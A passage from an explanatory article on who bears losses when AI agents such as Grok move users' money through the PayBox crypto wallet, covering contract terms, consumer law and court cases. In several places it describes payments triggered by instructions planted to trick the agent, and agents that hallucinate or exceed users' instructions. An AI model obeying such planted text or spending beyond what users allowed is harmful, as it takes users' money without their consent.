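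Under the residence rule, an Australian on holiday in Thailand would still be ineligible, while a Thai resident visiting Sydney might be able to keep using the feature. If MoonPay checked only the location of the internet connection, the results would be reversed.

Checking either one is harder in a chat. Someone who funds the wallet with existing crypto may never go through the onramp's identity check. When Grok calls PayBox, the request should come from SpaceXSI's servers, so its IP address wouldn't show where the user is. PayBox could check the user's own connection when they sign in or approve a transaction. But if Grok can act without approval, the user may not be connected to PayBox when the loan is made.

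Access may also vary by token, even in supported countries, according to Solana Compass, which cites CoinDesk. A user might be able to deposit USDC but not another stablecoin. MoonPay doesn't publish a list, but a user can ask Grok whether PayBox offers a particular Kamino deposit before buying the token for it.

The restriction could be a bigger problem for people who move between countries. If someone in Brazil borrows 400 USDC through Grok and then moves to Spain, the loan continues on Solana, but PayBox might no longer let Grok manage it. MoonPay doesn't say whether blocked users can still repay loans or withdraw deposits. The contract allows MoonPay to restrict access to an outside service at any time without notice, so the borrower would be safer arranging another way to repay before moving.

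### Can a blocked user go straight to Kamino?

The block applies only to MoonPay's connection to Kamino, so a user in a blocked region could technically still lend through the protocol itself. Kamino's programs on Solana accept valid transactions from any address and can't determine where its owner lives. The user could export their key from PayBox or send USDC to another wallet, then make the deposit with other software.

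Kamino's website is separate from those programs, and its operator can block visitors from particular countries or exclude them in its terms. Those terms are worth reading before using the site. Giving PayBox a false country of residence would also break its contract, which requires users to provide accurate information.

It's less clear whether PayBox would sign a Kamino transaction that Grok built without the plugin. If MoonPay blocks only the plugin, the transaction might go through as an ordinary request to use a blockchain program, but if MoonPay also screens for Kamino's contracts, PayBox would refuse. Testing this could leave a user's money stuck, because PayBox might sign the deposit and later refuse to sign the withdrawal.

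## Who bears the loss when a transaction goes wrong?

The user usually bears the loss. The companies behind PayBox, Grok and Grok Bot all have terms that make users responsible for what an AI they connect does with their money. British and EU consumer law could override some of those terms, but a user seeking compensation would still have to show that one of the companies did something wrong.

### What PayBox users agree to

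Under MoonPay's terms of 6 August 2026, any operation that an AI client submits with valid credentials and within its grant counts as authorised by the user, "whether or not you reviewed it". If a user lets Grok make payments of up to $50 without asking, and Grok sends $50 to a stranger, the contract treats that as the user's own payment. The same would probably apply to payments by a thief who got hold of Grok's credentials, until the user cut off access.

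Launchpad, the MoonPay company that signs the contract, gives no refunds for crypto transactions, even to victims of fraud. It excludes liability for lost crypto even when its own negligence caused the loss. Users also agree to cover Launchpad's losses and legal costs if a claim arises from the service.

Despite its exclusions, Launchpad remains liable for death or personal injury, for fraud, and for "any statutory liability not capable of limitation". The last exception matters most because it preserves whatever consumer protections the user's national law makes compulsory.

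Launchpad also states that it allows only operations that the grant permits or the user approves. If the user approved a $50 swap and PayBox carried out a $500 one, the user could argue that Launchpad broke the contract. PayBox's log and the blockchain record would be the main evidence.

A user with a complaint can email Launchpad, which aims to reply within 30 days. Because Launchpad's services are unregulated, users can't go to the British Virgin Islands' financial complaints tribunal. The next step is confidential arbitration before one arbitrator, under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA). The arbitration has its legal seat in the British Virgin Islands, and users can't combine their claims. The LCIA has charged £1,950 just to register a case, so arbitration doesn't make financial sense for a $500 loss.

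Users can withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason, but that doesn't undo transactions they have already made.

### What SpaceXSI accepts for Grok's mistakes

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) make the user responsible for "Agentic Actions", which are things Grok does on the user's behalf, including dealing with financial institutions. The user is also responsible for any resulting costs. SpaceXSI doesn't promise that these actions will be accurate or safe, and warns that they may contain "hallucinations", details the model has made up. Users who connect an outside service such as PayBox authorise SpaceXSI to send it their data.

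If a court held SpaceXSI liable anyway, the terms would cap the payment at $100 or the amount the user had paid SpaceXSI, whichever is greater. Someone who had paid $30 a month for five months could recover at most $150 of a $500 loss. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Most users have to sue in one of two Texas counties and can't join a class action. They have one year to bring a claim under federal law, and two years and a day under state law.

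Users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland get better terms. SpaceXSI accepts responsibility to them for losses that it causes by breaching its terms, or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. It would find it hard to argue that a mistaken payment was unforeseeable, because it warns about errors and mentions financial institutions in its own terms. But the clause that makes users responsible for Grok's actions applies to these users too, so a court would have to decide how the two clauses interact.

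People who use Grok inside X come under X's terms instead. Those terms also make users responsible for features that act autonomously, according to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026).

### One $500 mistake, three ways to pay

The table follows a $500 mistake through a token swap, a card purchase of crypto and an ordinary online purchase.

| What goes wrong | Who can reverse it | What the user must show |
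|---|---|---|
| Grok swaps $500 of USDC for a worthless copy of the token the user wanted | Nobody | That PayBox went beyond the grant or approval, or that Grok departed from a clear instruction and SpaceXSI is liable for it |
| The user buys $500 of crypto by card, and Grok supplies the wrong wallet address | MoonPay, before delivery; afterwards, the card company can reverse only the card payment | That the cardholder didn't make the purchase, or that MoonPay didn't deliver what they ordered |
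| Grok Bot buys the wrong $500 headphones with a Link card | The shop, through a return | That the return meets the shop's policy |

MoonPay tells PayBox users that wallet transactions, including swaps, follow the same rules as in any self-custodial wallet, so it has no process for disputing them. The issuers of USDC and PYUSD can freeze tokens at a particular address, but they usually do so for the police or a court. The user would need a saved copy of the chat to complain to SpaceXSI.

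MoonPay's *Terms of Use (Jersey ROW)* (2026) cover card purchases by buyers in countries that MoonPay's Jersey company serves. Buyers in the US, UK and EU have contracts with other MoonPay companies and should check those terms. The Jersey company can cancel an order if it suspects a mistake, but it doesn't have to, and it treats the sale as final once it has delivered the tokens. A user who notices a mistake should therefore contact MoonPay immediately. The company doesn't check the wallet address the user gives and accepts no liability if the address is wrong.

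The user could ask their card company for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. They would have a weak case because they made the purchase and MoonPay sent the tokens where they asked. MoonPay also reserves the right to pursue customers for losses from a chargeback, including the value of the crypto and card company fees. The outcome should differ if a thief used the card.

MoonPay can sometimes help with a misdirected transfer. If someone accidentally sends crypto to an address that belongs to MoonPay's provider, MoonPay asks for the transaction ID and a refund address the sender has used with MoonPay before. It may not be able to help people who ordered through a partner's platform.

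Link, Stripe's payment wallet, lets the user approve a maximum amount before the agent pays a shop. The approval doesn't cover the choice of product, so Link holds users responsible even if the agent buys something different from what it showed them. If the product is wrong, Link recommends contacting the agent's platform or returning the item to the shop.

The first suggestion may not help much. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make customers responsible for everything Grok Bot does, whether or not they intended or authorised it, unless the provider's gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused the loss. Returning the item is therefore the best hope. If the shop charged a 15% restocking fee and the user paid $20 for postage, the mistake would cost them $95.

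Link may refund up to $500 per transaction if it charged the user twice, charged them after they disconnected the agent, or processed a payment without their biometric approval. It also considers claims that a charge was unauthorised or fraudulent. The user has 120 days to apply and should include receipts and screenshots of the chat with the agent.

Users can also dispute the charge with their bank. But Stripe sometimes pays the shop with a separate card and collects the money from the user, who then doesn't get the benefits of their own card. These protections cover only Link accounts created in the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore, because the agent wallet is limited to those accounts.

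### How banks handle unauthorised payments

If a thief takes $500 from a bank account, the customer can often get most or all of it back. In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic payments from consumer accounts. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for no more than $50. Waiting longer can raise that limit to $500, and customers who don't report within 60 days of a statement may bear all later losses. A separate law limits liability on credit cards to $50.

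British and EU banks normally have to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after they learn of it. If someone used a stolen card, the customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in Britain or €50 in the EU, and more if the customer was grossly negligent. The bank must prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment, and a record that someone used the right card or password isn't necessarily enough.

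These rules apply only when a bank or payment company provides the account. A self-custodial wallet normally has no such company, so a PayBox user whose USDC disappears probably can't claim under them. The card payment that funds the wallet is still protected, but that protection doesn't cover the tokens bought with it.

US courts have disagreed about whether the law behind Regulation E covers accounts at crypto companies. In 2023, a federal judge in New York hearing a case against the trading platform Uphold accepted that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under that law. Another judge in the same court dismissed a similar claim that year because the customer had opened the account as an investment.

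In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting Regulation E to cover stablecoins and some crypto wallets that people use for payments. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

EU law goes further for some stablecoins. It treats USDC as electronic money, and the European Banking Authority advised in June 2025 that a crypto company's transfers of such tokens for clients can count as a payment service. PayBox could therefore owe users some of a payment company's duties if it makes transfers for them, though MoonPay denies that it does. SOL isn't electronic money, so transferring it wouldn't count as a payment service.

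### Why a payment by Grok may count as authorised

Even where bank rules apply, they may not cover a mistake by an AI that the customer chose to connect. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives their card to a relative is fully liable even if the relative spends more than they agreed. This lasts until the customer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. A bank could argue that the same rule applies to a customer who gives Grok access to an account.

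Grok isn't a legal person, but that may not help the customer, because a court could treat Grok as a tool and the payment as the customer's own.

A payment triggered by a planted instruction is harder to classify. Under the same commentary, a payment is unauthorised if the thief got the customer's card or password through fraud. A criminal who tricks Grok doesn't need the password, because Grok already has access, so the bank could call the payment authorised. The customer could reply that the criminal initiated the payment and that only Grok had the customer's permission. The customer has the better argument on fairness, but the rule's wording doesn't clearly settle the matter.

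The test under British and EU law is whether the customer consented to the payment, or to a series of payments that includes it. A passkey approval for one specific payment would be strong evidence of consent. If the customer has let an AI act within limits, a payment within those limits may also count as consented to, but one that breaks them should not.

Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) treat connecting an agent to Link as authorising its transactions, even those that result from a hallucination or go against the user's instructions. Link's own protection for US users against unauthorised transactions therefore doesn't apply, unless a technical failure by Stripe caused the problem. US law doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under Regulation E, so this clause alone doesn't determine what a customer's bank owes them.

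### When software makes a contract

In the US, a contract made by a person's software can bind them even if they never saw its terms. This rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted. New York has its own law on electronic records, and a similar federal rule applies nationwide. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing each step. If Grok Bot orders headphones, the buyer can't cancel the contract just because they didn't read the order.

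UETA lets someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's software cancel the transaction if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. They must report the error promptly, return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A customer who types 50 instead of 5 at a checkout with no confirmation page might qualify.

That rule fits Grok badly because it covers an error by a person, and Grok's user is relying on their own software. A court might also decide that PayBox's approval screen gave the user a chance to correct the mistake. In a pool swap, there may be nobody to return the tokens to.

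The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999 and was written with much simpler programs in mind. Its official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. But the comment also says that AI might one day act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to reflect that.

### Which terms might a British or EU court reject?

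The exclusion for negligence is one of the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and can't exclude that duty in its contract. If careless programming let Grok make a $500 payment despite a $50 limit, Launchpad probably couldn't rely on the exclusion.

The arbitration clause also looks weak for small claims. British law automatically treats a consumer arbitration clause as unfair when the claim is for £5,000 or less, which includes the $500 examples. EU law lists clauses that push consumers into certain kinds of arbitration as potentially unfair. In both places, consumers can generally sue at home if the company directed its business to their country.

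An arbitrator in California rejected a claim by a customer of the crypto exchange Kraken who had lost about £600,000. In 2023, the High Court in London refused to enforce the award, partly because the arbitrator hadn't applied British consumer law.

Launchpad's choice of British Virgin Islands law might not prevent a similar result. The UK's rules on unfair terms apply even if a contract specifies foreign law, as long as the contract has a close connection with the UK. EU consumers have comparable protection.

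For other terms, a court would ask whether they create a significant imbalance against the consumer, contrary to good faith. The customer's promise to cover Launchpad's losses is very broad and could fail that test. The threat to pursue customers over chargebacks could also fail it if MoonPay used it against someone whose chargeback was justified.

The clause that makes users responsible for operations within the grant is more likely to be enforced, because the user chooses the grant and Launchpad explains the consequence fairly clearly. A court might still refuse to apply the clause to a payment that a thief made with credentials stolen from PayBox itself.

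A user who gets a term struck out would still have to prove that Launchpad caused the loss. If Grok chose a fake token and the user approved the swap, PayBox worked as intended. The user would need to show a separate failure, such as an approval screen that didn't identify the token properly. A user who won might still have to enforce the judgment in the British Virgin Islands, which could cost more than $500.

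### Should the companies share the loss?

Launchpad's best argument against refunds is that it can't see the user's conversation with Grok, so it can't tell a mistake by Grok from a trade the user now regrets. If Launchpad refunded every alleged mistake, some users would keep their winning trades and blame Grok for the losing ones.

Launchpad also can't recover tokens from a blockchain, so it would have to pay refunds out of its own money. If it earned 1% on each $500 trade, one full refund would use up its income from 100 trades. All users, including careful ones, would pay for refunds through higher fees.

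The argument for consumers starts with Roberts's description of PayBox as a wallet for non-technical users. The contract requires users to declare that they are "financially and technically sophisticated enough" to understand the risks and that they have a working knowledge of tokens that follow Ethereum's ERC-20 standard. Someone who chose PayBox because they don't understand blockchains can't truthfully agree to that.

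Only MoonPay can improve PayBox's approval screen and limits, and it would have a stronger reason to do so if it had to pay for some mistakes.

The fairest division would depend on the cause. Launchpad should pay when PayBox breaks the user's limits or displays a transaction incorrectly, because only MoonPay can prevent that. SpaceXSI has a similar responsibility when Grok fails to follow a clear instruction that the user can prove. Users should bear the loss on an investment they understood and approved. Losses from fraud through planted instructions are the hardest to assign. There is a good case for the companies sharing them, up to a limit, because few users can detect this kind of fraud.

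### Court cases and proposals

A dispute over simpler software gives some idea of how a court might approach Grok. In 2017 a fault on the crypto exchange Quoine led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed them, and the trading firm that had profited sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine in 2020, treating the trading programs as tools and asking what the programmer had known when writing them. That question is harder to answer for Grok, because nobody programs its individual trades in advance.

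In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot said. A Grok user could cite this decision, but Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, whereas Grok would be describing someone else's token.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser that could shop using customers' Amazon accounts. The dispute is about whether the AI may access Amazon's site, so a ruling wouldn't decide who pays for a wrong order.

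In 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system caused their loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it probably won't help someone whose AI made a bad swap.

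In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that would make banks refund customers who fall for criminals posing as bank staff. Online platforms would have to reimburse the banks if they knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. A similar rule for payments by AI agents could make a social network share the loss if it ignored reports of a post that tricked agents into sending money.

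In September 2025, Google proposed the Agent Payments Protocol, which creates signed records of what a user asked an agent to buy and what they approved. Google worked with Coinbase on a version for crypto. Such a record would help with Launchpad's objection that it can't see the prompt. If a user had authorised $50 of SOL and Grok requested $500 of something else, the companies could compare the record with the request and see where the mistake began.
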